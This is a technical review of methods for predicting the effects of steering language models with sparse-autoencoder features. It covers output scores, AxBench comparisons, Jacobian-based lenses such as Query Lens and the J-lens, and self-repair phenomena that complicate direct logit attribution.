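Arad and colleagues class the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. But teachers are obviously connected with primary school, so the feature may well have influenced the text through words that are not on its list. A low output score means that the list poorly predicts what the feature does, but the feature may still have a considerable effect.

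A high output score can also be misleading, because some features have high input scores as well. One layer-18 feature projects mainly to "contact" but made Gemma-2-2B write "lenses". Another, at layer 17, projects to "long" and produced "term". Both generated tokens appear lower in the features' own lists, so they contribute to a high output score even though the features behave like word detectors. Arad and colleagues measured how often each generated token appears next to the feature's top projected token in ordinary text, relative to chance. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to generate tokens that often appear next to their top token, whether their output scores were high or low. The comparison used only 100 to 200 token pairs per model, but it supports their suggestion that features with two high scores are less suitable for steering.

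### What depth predicts and what the trial run adds

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer, 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. This fits the earlier interpretation that Gemma's early-layer lists reflect recognition of the current word. A feature's layer number therefore gives a rough forecast, without any computation, of whether its list will be useful for steering.

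To measure steering itself, they generated up to 20 tokens from each of 50 neutral openings at 12 strengths. Generation success is the average number of tokens from L per text. They discarded strengths that gave more than three of these tokens per text, then chose the strength with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely another model finds the text.

Without any selection, average generation success was 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features from later layers (from layer 16 in the 2B model and layer 24 in the 9B model) raised it to about 0.8, and keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Selecting by depth alone therefore helps, but the trial run improves the average more. A much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of features and still added around 0.4 to the average. Random subsets of the same size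 gave no significant improvement.

This evaluation is partly circular. The output score and generation success both depend on the same 20 tokens, and "In my experience," is one of the 50 openings, so the score is nearly the first step of one of the runs it is supposed to predict. The result still shows that a feature's effect on one next token tends to carry over to other openings and longer texts. But the sentence about the teacher would not count as a generation success, while a text that mentions hair for no reason would.

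### How much the filter adds on AxBench

AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, provides a more independent test. It pairs each SAE feature with a written description of a concept, usually derived from the text that activates the feature. A language model that doesn't see the projected tokens gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is their harmonic mean. AxBench reported that SAEs performed poorly. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with and without their filter. They compared their results with the published scores for other methods, including LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

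| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as first reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as first reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as first reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a roughly threefold improvement over the scores first reported. Their filter raised the score to 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered runs at layer 20, and to 1.2 times at layer 31. The unfiltered runs already showed about 29 percent of the total gain at layer 20 and 75 percent at layer 31.

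Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher unfiltered scores may come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judging. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas the original benchmark used a version of GPT-4o. The order of averaging probably matters too. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each text and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five texts and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose half the answers express the concept perfectly but ignore the instruction, the other half do the reverse, and all are fluent. Every answer gets a zero on one rating, so the benchmark's method gives 0. Averaging first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean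 of these is 1.2.

This difference makes the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 unreliable, but it does not affect the comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAEs. The filter also makes the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 unreliable. Each concept comes with one feature, so discarding the feature also discards the concept, and the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the published scores for the other methods cover the full set. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature fails the filter still needs another feature or method.

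The figures above come from the May 2025 preprint. Arad and colleagues described filtered SAEs as "competitive with" supervised methods in that abstract, but changed the wording to "matching" in the abstract of the version published that November. In the preprint, filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 but scored below LoRA at both layers, and simple prompting scored about twice as high as any SAE result.

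### A selector that does not use the token list

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the output score on 90 SAEs that they had trained themselves, at a middle layer of three models. They also tried a selector of their own, Δ Token Confidence. This too amplifies a feature on a short neutral prompt, but it ignores the projected tokens. In the version they used, it is the change in the negative log-probability of whichever token is most likely:

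Δ = log(highest probability before steering) − log(highest probability after steering).

A large change in either direction marks a feature as a candidate. The table gives average steering scores on the AxBench scale.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

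Selecting by output score raised the average by 71 to 80 percent, close to the improvement Arad and colleagues obtained at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. This is good evidence that the output score works outside the dictionaries its inventors tested it on.

The advantage of Δ Token Confidence is less secure. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52 percent improvement over the output score, but this figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The direct improvements over the output score are 41, 37 and 13 percent. In their breakdown by model and SAE architecture, the output score was ahead in 3 of the 15 combinations, once by 0.389 to 0.143.

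Δ Token Confidence also benefited from the steering experiment it was meant to predict. Wang and colleagues formed several groups of features for each SAE, some with only one to five features in each direction, steered with every group, and kept the one that scored best. Some of the chosen groups will have scored best by luck. Wang and colleagues had both selectors keep the same number of features, but this does not remove the benefit of choosing a group after seeing its scores.

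The true difference between the selectors may be small, but a selector with no token list still does about as well as one with a list, so most of the output score's predictive power may come from the trial run and little from the projection. The projection is still useful for predicting what the effect will be. If the "primary" feature makes the model almost certain to write "school", Δ Token Confidence will be large but won't indicate the subject.

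### Do readable activations predict steering?

A more common way to choose a feature is to read the texts that activate it. Wang and colleagues tested whether features that are easy to describe from these texts also steer well. For each feature, a language model wrote a description from example texts, then used it to predict which of 14 new excerpts would activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

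Across the 90 SAEs, average interpretability and average steering performance had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95 percent interval, 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, where about 50 features are active on each token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more. After selection by Δ Token Confidence, the overall correlation fell to 0.08 (interval, −0.06 to 0.22).

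Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict the performance of the best steering features. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the modest correlation before selection. The intervals for the two correlations overlap, and scores from a few selected features are noisier than averages over a hundred, which would weaken any correlation. They also compared whole dictionaries, so their results do not show whether the more interpretable features within one dictionary steer better.

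Jørgensen and Hansen got a better result for activations by changing how they labelled features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had given them, such as "baseball". A feature counted as present in a post if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens. After removing rare tags and any features with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches. On instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the matched features steered about as well as the published LoRA result for several forums, though not as well as prompting.

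Dropping the output score from this procedure made only a modest difference. Features chosen without it also steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen judged both sets by their existing Neuronpedia labels, so better labels cannot be the whole explanation. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' view that activations are poor predictors of steering, probably because the two groups measured different things. If a feature fires on much of a post about baseball, it tracks the topic, which usually continues into the next sentence. But a feature that fires only on the word "primary" tracks a word the model has already read, and the next word is usually something else.

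These results are again hard to compare with LoRA's, because LoRA was scored on the benchmark's original concepts, and forum tags are often simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than on the original benchmark. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the judge was too strict. It gave no credit to a "cavalry" feature for a sentence about a hungry horse, or to a "Spain" feature for a code comment in Spanish. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with a public set of SAEs, so the success with Gemma may not extend to other models.

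*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared three sources for describing a feature in words: the texts that activate it most, its vocabulary projection, and the tokens that become more likely when the experimenter amplifies it in a running model. The paper tested how well each description captured what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output. Combining all three sources gave the best results on both tests. The projection therefore seems worth using in a description even if it predicts the feature's effect poorly by itself.

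### A candidate that uses only the weights

All the selectors so far need either recorded activations or a trial run. SAELogits' *Results*, an undated page from a steering project, proposes a static alternative called purity, the average projected score of a feature's top tokens. The idea is that a feature with a few very high scores can make its tokens appear at a strength low enough to keep the text fluent. The page compares two features related to joy. Steering with one, which projects to words such as "appreciate" and has a purity of 18.3, produced broken English before any joy appeared. Steering with the other, which projects to words such as "celebration" and has a purity of 100, produced a coherent story about a celebration.

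One pair of features is very little evidence, and the page reports no correlation between purity and steering performance. The project's full method scored 0.351 on AxBench at layer 31, compared with 0.140 for SAEs as first reported. But the method also used labelled examples and a language model that checked the projected tokens. It used purity only to order the candidates for the language model.

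Purity also seems unlikely to predict steering effects at every depth. Liu and Deng found many lists dominated by a few tokens in Gemma's early layers, where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. A feature that detects "primary" could have very high purity and still make the model write "school". This is less likely at layer 31 of a 42-layer model, because fewer layers remain to turn a recognised word into a prediction of the next one.

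## Adding the response of later layers

The "primary" feature made Gemma-2-2B write "school" because later layers responded to what steering had added. If the added change is small enough, every later layer responds in proportion to the size of the change, and a forecast can use derivatives to include that response. But the derivatives depend on the state of the residual stream, so a forecast that includes them usually can't be made from the weights alone.

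### From one block to the whole network

Suppose a small change δ in the stream reaches some later layer. The residual connection carries δ forward unaltered, and the attention block adds its own response, which for small δ is a matrix J_A times δ. The MLP block then does the same with a matrix J_M. These matrices are the Jacobians of the two blocks, including the normalisation step in front of each. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, the change after each block is

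after attention: (I + J_A)δ

after the MLP: (I + J_M)(I + J_A)δ

Each further layer multiplies the change by two more factors of this kind. Let P be the product of all the factors after the layer where steering takes place. Leaving out the final normalisation, the change in the logits is

y(α) − y(0) ≈ αUPd.

Lee and colleagues build Query Lens on this formula. When only one layer remains, multiplying out the product gives four terms:

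UPd = Ud + UJ_A d + UJ_M d + UJ_M J_A d.

The first term is the vocabulary projection, which is the result of replacing P with I. The next two are the separate responses of attention and the MLP to the steering vector, and the last is the MLP's response to the change in attention's output. Every additional layer multiplies the number of terms by four, so ten layers give more than a million. A program can avoid summing them individually by carrying a single vector through the layers and applying one factor at a time, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary forward pass.

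A simple MLP shows which parts of this calculation the weights supply. If the block multiplies its input by W_in, applies an activation function to each neuron and multiplies the result by W_out, then, leaving normalisation aside,

J_M = W_out S W_in,

where S is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each neuron's activation function. With ReLU neurons, each slope is 1 if the neuron is firing and 0 if it isn't. The other two matrices are weights, so the analyst lacks only the list of neurons that are firing, but that list changes from token to token. Attention depends on the context in a similar way, through the positions it draws from and how far a small change would redirect it.

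### How many promoted tokens the Jacobians recover

Lee and colleagues took the states they needed from about 33,000 tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared Query Lens with the plain projection on four models. They sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of GPT-2 Small, and 100 from each of four layers in each of the other three models.

To measure which tokens steering actually promotes, they used 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They fixed each feature at two strengths, chosen to shift the next-token distribution by KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. They averaged each vocabulary token's rise in the ranking over openings and strengths, and kept the 25 tokens that rose most. Promoted-token overlap is the share of these 25 that are also in a method's top 25.

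| Model | SAE size | Plain projection | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 65,000 | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 65,000 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 32,000 | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

In GPT-2 Small, the plain projection correctly predicts about 3.1 of the 25 tokens and Query Lens about 3.8. Both are far better than chance, since a random list of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would score around 0.05 percent. The improvement is clearest in Gemma-3-270M. For Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B, the 95 percent intervals of the two methods overlap, although Query Lens also scored higher in all five further combinations of model and SAE that Lee and colleagues tried. Scores were lowest in the largest model, Gemma-3-4B, where the projection scored 2.8 percent and Query Lens 3.5 percent with a 65,000-feature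 SAE.

The figures are low partly because the test measures promotion by change in percentile rank. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that climbs from rank 500 to rank 1 gains only one percentile point, while one that climbs from rank 40,000 to rank 20,000 gains 40, even if its probability remains negligible. The 25 "most promoted" tokens may therefore include many that the model would never write, and a method that correctly predicted the likely next words could still score badly. This affects both methods, so the comparison between them is more informative than the absolute numbers.

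Lee and colleagues also measure the derivatives on passages from The Pile but test them on short neutral openings, where different neurons fire and attention has different positions to draw from.

### Why distance from the output makes it harder

Lee and colleagues broke the results down by layer for Gemma-3-1B, this time with a 16,000-feature SAE. They added an intermediate method that keeps the identity and each block's own response to the feature but drops the products of Jacobians, which capture how one block responds to another's response. They also measured how much the forecast varies with context, using the relative variance of g, the vector Pd for one token of text. Relative variance is the share of g's average squared length that the mean of g does not account for.

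| Layer (of 26) | Plain projection | Single responses only | Full product | Relative variance of the full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layer 7, the Jacobians raise the overlap more than fourfold, but only to 4.6 percent. At layer 22, the plain projection is the best of the three. Few layers remain after that point, so their response adds little that can be predicted, and estimating it introduces noise.

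The relative variance helps explain the poor result at layer 7. A value of 0.89 means that the average vector accounts for only 11 percent of the squared length, so most of what later layers do with a feature depends on the surrounding text. This agrees with Hoang and colleagues' ablation results. A fixed list of tokens cannot capture an effect that depends so much on context, however accurate the derivatives are.

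The full product varies more than the sum of single responses because multiplication compounds variation. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which each Jacobian is an independent random number. If these numbers have mean 0 and variance 0.1, then by their formula the product of ten factors has 1.6 times the variance of the corresponding sum. For 36 factors (two for each of 18 layers), the ratio is 8.3. In Gemma-3-1B, the extra terms did not improve accuracy at any of the four layers.

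The best method also differs between features at the same layer. Choosing the best of the three methods for each feature would raise the overlap by a further 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues made that choice after seeing the steering results, so that gain is an upper limit for any rule that selects a method without them.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the token lists depend on the sample of text. In GPT-2 Small, the lists from three separate samples of The Pile shared about 89 percent of their combined tokens. From this, the researchers conclude that a Query Lens explanation is a property of the feature, not the sample. The result shows that 33,000 tokens are enough to estimate an average over The Pile, but not that the average describes any particular prompt or that another kind of text would give the same one.

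### Why the tuned lens does not help

The tuned lens is an older correction to the logit lens. It uses a matrix A and an offset b, trained for each layer so that U(Ah + b), where h is the state at that layer, comes close to the model's final prediction. In the models that Lee and colleagues tested, it cut the KL divergence from the final prediction by 42 to 79 percent compared with the logit lens. But when they applied it to SAE features, its overlap was no better than the plain projection's.

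Lee and colleagues suggest that the map, trained on whole states that combine many active features, does not carry over to a single decoder vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reports that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matrix A was almost the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the offset b. The offset adds the same token scores for every feature, so it can't help distinguish one feature's effects from another's. If the smaller models behave the same way, this would explain more specifically why the columns in the table above are nearly identical.

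Predicting the output from a state also differs from predicting the effect of changing that state. The tuned lens is trained to do the first, so it can use anything in the state that tends to accompany the eventual output, whether or not it causes that output. If two directions usually appear together and only one affects the next token, a fitted map may rely on both and wrongly predict an effect from steering along the other. A Jacobian measures the effect of changing one direction while everything else at that layer stays the same.

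### Does each layer read its own part of a feature?

Lee and colleagues also used their derivatives to study how different layers respond to the same feature. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, they took 1,000 decoder vectors and computed every later layer's response to them. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, they fitted a rank-64 matrix that predicts the response from the decoder vector. The stream has 768 dimensions, so each matrix can use only a small subspace of it. On features left out of the fitting, the matrices explained about 57 percent of the responses' squared length.

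Lee and colleagues then compared the subspaces on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Overlap averaged 0.57 for two matrices with the same later layer and 0.15 for two with different later layers. Random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.08. They propose that each layer reads features through its own low-dimensional "channel".

However, their overlap measurement compares the column spaces of the fitted matrices, which contain the responses a layer writes, while the directions a layer is sensitive to lie in the row spaces. It therefore shows that a layer's responses lie in much the same subspace wherever the feature came from. This is less surprising, since all of an MLP's responses pass through the same output weights. Each layer may well read through its own subspace too, but testing that directly would require comparing the row spaces.

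The 57 percent is perhaps the more useful number for forecasting, because it shows that a matrix fitted once can predict a good part of one layer's average response to a feature that was not used to fit it.

### The Jacobian lens: one matrix per layer

Gurnee and colleagues use a single fixed matrix for everything after a given layer. Let h_t be the stream at layer l and position t, and let h′_s be the final stream at position s. Their matrix is

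J̄ = average of ∂h′_s/∂h_t over prompts, positions t, and positions s ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies a state by J̄, normalises the result and applies the unembedding U. For a steering direction d, the forecast is UJ̄d. Computing J̄ takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but the J-lens needed only ten to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts. Once J̄ has been computed, forecasting the effect of a new direction takes little more computation than a vocabulary projection.

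The average includes later positions, so a high score means that the direction makes a token more likely at some point from now on, not necessarily as the next token. Each row of UJ̄ is also a direction in the stream, the one that raises a given token's logit fastest on average. One can therefore also start from a word and use the matrix to choose a steering vector for it.

Most of the steering tests use it this way. Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts by swapping the state's coordinates along the concepts' J-lens directions, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. In one prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet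 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 percent of the time for Haiku 4.5. When the model had to name an item it had thought of, a swap brought the new item into its five most likely answers 88 percent of the time. J-lens directions flipped the answers substantially more often than logit lens or tuned lens directions did.

These results are strong for interventions chosen with the matrix, but they are weaker evidence for forecasts. Gurnee and colleagues start from a word and find a direction, whereas a forecaster has to work from a direction, often an SAE feature, to the words. The strength of a swap also depends on the model's state on the current prompt.

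Other tests by Gurnee and colleagues show how much a fixed forecast leaves out. In one, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The swap was the same in both tasks, and so was anything one could have computed from J̄, but the model used that information only to name the author. In another experiment, they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, which one can find out only by recording activations.

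### Replications, and what they measured

An independent review, written at Anthropic's invitation, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a matrix averaged over only 25 prompts. It considered the swaps on unstated intermediate steps among the most convincing evidence. It also warned that averaging gives only approximate directions, and that the error should matter more for interventions than for reading states. Ablating an approximate direction leaves part of the concept in place, and steering harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

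A replication on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. More data and different settings did not change the outcome. The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on the next five tokens, which is a more serious failure because its definition includes later positions.

The failure on the next token agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues report. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token distribution through most of the network. They consider this acceptable because they designed the lens to find concepts the model is working with, not to predict its output.

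Neither result is much evidence about forecasting an intervention. A linear approximation to the later layers has a slope and an offset, and the J-lens keeps only the slope. The missing offset can badly distort the scores when one reads a whole state, but it cancels when one predicts the difference between a steered and an unsteered run. The GPT-2 replication did not involve steering, while Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small and found that Jacobians improved the forecast. The logit lens may be good at reading this model's states even though derivatives are still useful for predicting changes.

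A more serious difficulty is that the matrix depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted separate J-lenses to English and Chinese text and applied them to identical states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted to different samples of the same language differed on at most 10 percent. The difference is partly in wording. When He and colleagues broke the scores down into features shared across the vocabulary, the same feature contributed most to both top tokens for up to 78 percent of prompts. Changing the corpus may therefore affect a forecast of the topic less than a forecast of the exact tokens.

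### What an average of slopes means

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical account of the averaged matrix. They treat the later output as a function f of the state h and compare two ways of reducing f to one matrix. The first is the average Jacobian. The second is the least-squares slope, the matrix that best predicts f(h) from h over the states that occur in practice. If h has a Gaussian distribution, a classical identity due to Charles Stein makes them equal:

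average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

If h is not Gaussian, the two matrices can differ. Even the best matrix leaves an error wherever f is curved. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both kinds of error shrink as the starting layer approaches the output. This is consistent with the noisy readings Gurnee and colleagues obtained from the first third of their model.

Yan and colleagues add the two squared errors to get a total, but one is an error in the output and the other is a difference between matrices. Combining them requires weighting the matrix difference by the covariance of h, so the total is right only if that covariance is the identity.

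Their analysis also takes the least-squares slope as the standard, which makes sense for reading states. For a small intervention, the right quantity is the average Jacobian, whatever the distribution of h, because it is defined as the average effect of a small change to h. The least-squares slope also absorbs correlations with other token positions, which steering at one position does not reproduce, so a difference between the slope and the average Jacobian does not show that the forecast is wrong.

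The average can still be wrong for every prompt. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if the neuron fires in a third of contexts, the true slope for "hot" is −2 in those contexts and 1 in the rest, so the average slope is zero. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' squared size, so a few sensitive positions can dominate J̄. Building the lens from only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions improved its reading of intermediate concepts.

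One alternative is to compute a separate matrix for each prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) does this with a "detached Jacobian", which treats the nonlinear parts of the computation as constants and reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. But a detached Jacobian can mispredict the effect of even a tiny push, because it holds fixed things that the push would alter. For example, if we treat the second x in f(x) = x · x as a constant at x = 3, we get a slope of 3. This gives the correct output, 3 × 3 = 9, but the true rate of change is 6.

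### Jet expansions

Jet expansions, presented at ICLR 2026, include later layers without any recorded text. A jet is a truncated Taylor series, and an ordinary Jacobian supplies its first-order term. Query Lens expands around states from a corpus, whereas a jet expansion expands around the separate terms that the network adds together, such as a token's embedding, which an analyst can get from the weights. The result is a sum of contributions from chosen paths through the network, and the logit lens is a special case.

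The remainder contains whatever the chosen terms don't capture, and it is not guaranteed to be small. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1) and its input is the sum of two terms, each equal to 0.8, so its output is 0.6. Expanding to order zero around each term separately gives 0 both times, which leaves the whole effect in the remainder. Terms that matter only in combination are common in a deep network, and computing the remainder exactly requires running the model. A jet expansion therefore doesn't need the data that Query Lens does, but it may omit the response it was meant to include.

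| Method | What it needs beyond the weights | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Nothing | The response of all later layers |
| Jet expansion | Nothing, once the analyst has chosen the paths and order | A nonlinear remainder |
| Query Lens | States from a corpus, and a derivative pass for each feature | Curvature |
| Jacobian lens | Derivatives averaged over a corpus, computed once per layer | Curvature and differences between contexts |
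| Tuned lens | A corpus and a training run | The difference between cause and correlation |

For SAE features, all five also need the trained dictionary.

### When the push is large

A Jacobian forecast is accurate for small pushes. The exact change from a push of size α is the integral of the slope over strengths from 0 to α, but the forecast uses the slope at 0 throughout. It therefore misses neurons that start or stop firing as the push grows, and attention that moves to other positions. It also predicts the same order of tokens at every strength.

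At moderate strengths, ignoring curvature reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues compared Query Lens with a forecast based on a finite step, in which they set the feature's activation to 1, 5 or 10 and recorded the change in the logits. Although the finite step includes curvature, Query Lens had the higher overlap in all four main models. In another test, on Qwen-3-4B with a dictionary trained on MLP outputs, the finite step was slightly ahead, at 7.5 percent versus 6.9 percent. The best step varied from 1 in GPT-2 Small to 10 in Gemma-3-270M, and Lee and colleagues did not match it to the strengths they used in the steering test. A better-matched step might do better, but using it would be closer to running the steering experiment itself.

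Another option is to keep the later layers but simplify their input. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) sends a single state through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other positions. The MLPs keep their nonlinearity, though by default the method weakens the last fifth of the network. In tests on a wide range of language and vision-language models, it usually recovered concepts better than the J-lens did, and at earlier layers. Edits designed using this isolated path also shifted the full model's output towards the intended concept more than edits based on other lenses did. The method still uses a tangent to choose the size of each edit, and it needs the model's state on the specific prompt.

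At extreme strengths, the plain projection predicts better than the Jacobians because the steered logits approach U N(d), as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved. The tangent forecast, αUPd, assumes that the later layers' response grows in proportion to the steering strength α, so it still favours tokens that depend on that response after the response has levelled off.

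## Direct logit attribution and compensating components

Direct logit attribution uses a component's actual output on a particular prompt, but it holds every later layer fixed. Ablating the component changes the residual stream that later layers receive, and their response often compensates for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Some of the effect comes from the division in the final normalisation, and some from later components that were already counteracting the ablated one, so the term is misleading if it suggests a purpose.

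### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of the logit change that the component's own direct effect does not explain:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5 if all later layers are held fixed. If the logit falls by only 0.2 when the later layers can respond, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The attribution correctly measures the head's direct contribution but overestimates the effect of ablating it by a factor of 2.5.

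### The Hydra effect

Researchers had already found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which contributed more to an answer after other heads were removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the layer's direct effect on the most likely token with the effect of ablating the layer.

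McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect implied, since ablation can also disrupt later computations. For most prompts and layers it did less, and the direct effect correlated well with the effect of ablation only in late layers. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, now lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

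McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways in which ablating a component can leave the output unchanged. In one, a later component always writes the exact opposite of what the first one writes, so the first has no net effect even before it is ablated. In the other, a backup component writes nothing until the first is missing, then writes what the first would have written.

On these factual prompts, a straight-line fit to the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation at layer 23 of 32. An analyst could therefore have corrected the attribution at that layer with a single factor, after measuring that factor through ablations.

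### Single heads on ordinary text

That regularity disappeared when Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on general text. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated passage, using up to a million tokens per model. Many late heads showed self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the correct token's logit rose.

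Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no later component. Removing a head's output changes the normalisation's divisor, which rescales every logit, as also happens when one steers after the last layer. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one. If only the normalisation comes after the head, rescaling the original logit adds 0.30 and losing the direct effect subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2 percent change in the divisor can produce roughly the repair in the earlier example. The divisor usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank on 91 percent when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on all of them when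 it was replaced with zero.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the share due to normalisation at around 30 percent. They calculate this as a share of the head's direct effect, but their summary describes it as a share of the self-repair. In the example above, 30 percent of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half the repair, while 30 percent of the repair would be 0.09. They also cap each token's value between 0 and 100 percent and advise readers to treat the figure as a rough indication.

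Much of the remaining repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. The early component's attribution is x, but removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the final MLP layer that behaved like this, and a few of them often accounted for much of the layer's repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect on over 40 percent of the tokens they examined. But different neurons were involved on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16 percent of tokens, so a fixed list of opposing neurons would not have corrected the forecast.

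### A head that later heads erase

The erasure was much more consistent in one small model, GELU-4L, which has four layers of eight attention heads. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) measured how long a head's output b remains in the residual stream a by computing the projection ratio, (a · b)/‖b‖². The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction.

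For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91 percent of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues kept that output out of the part of the six heads that determines what they write, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so what the six heads wrote depended on the first head's output.

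This makes the first head's attribution misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution indicates that the head favours "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then gave the head 300 unrelated passages as input, without changing the rest of the run. Its attribution barely changed, and the same happened on three other prompts. Four other heads with high attributions lost much of that attribution in this test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

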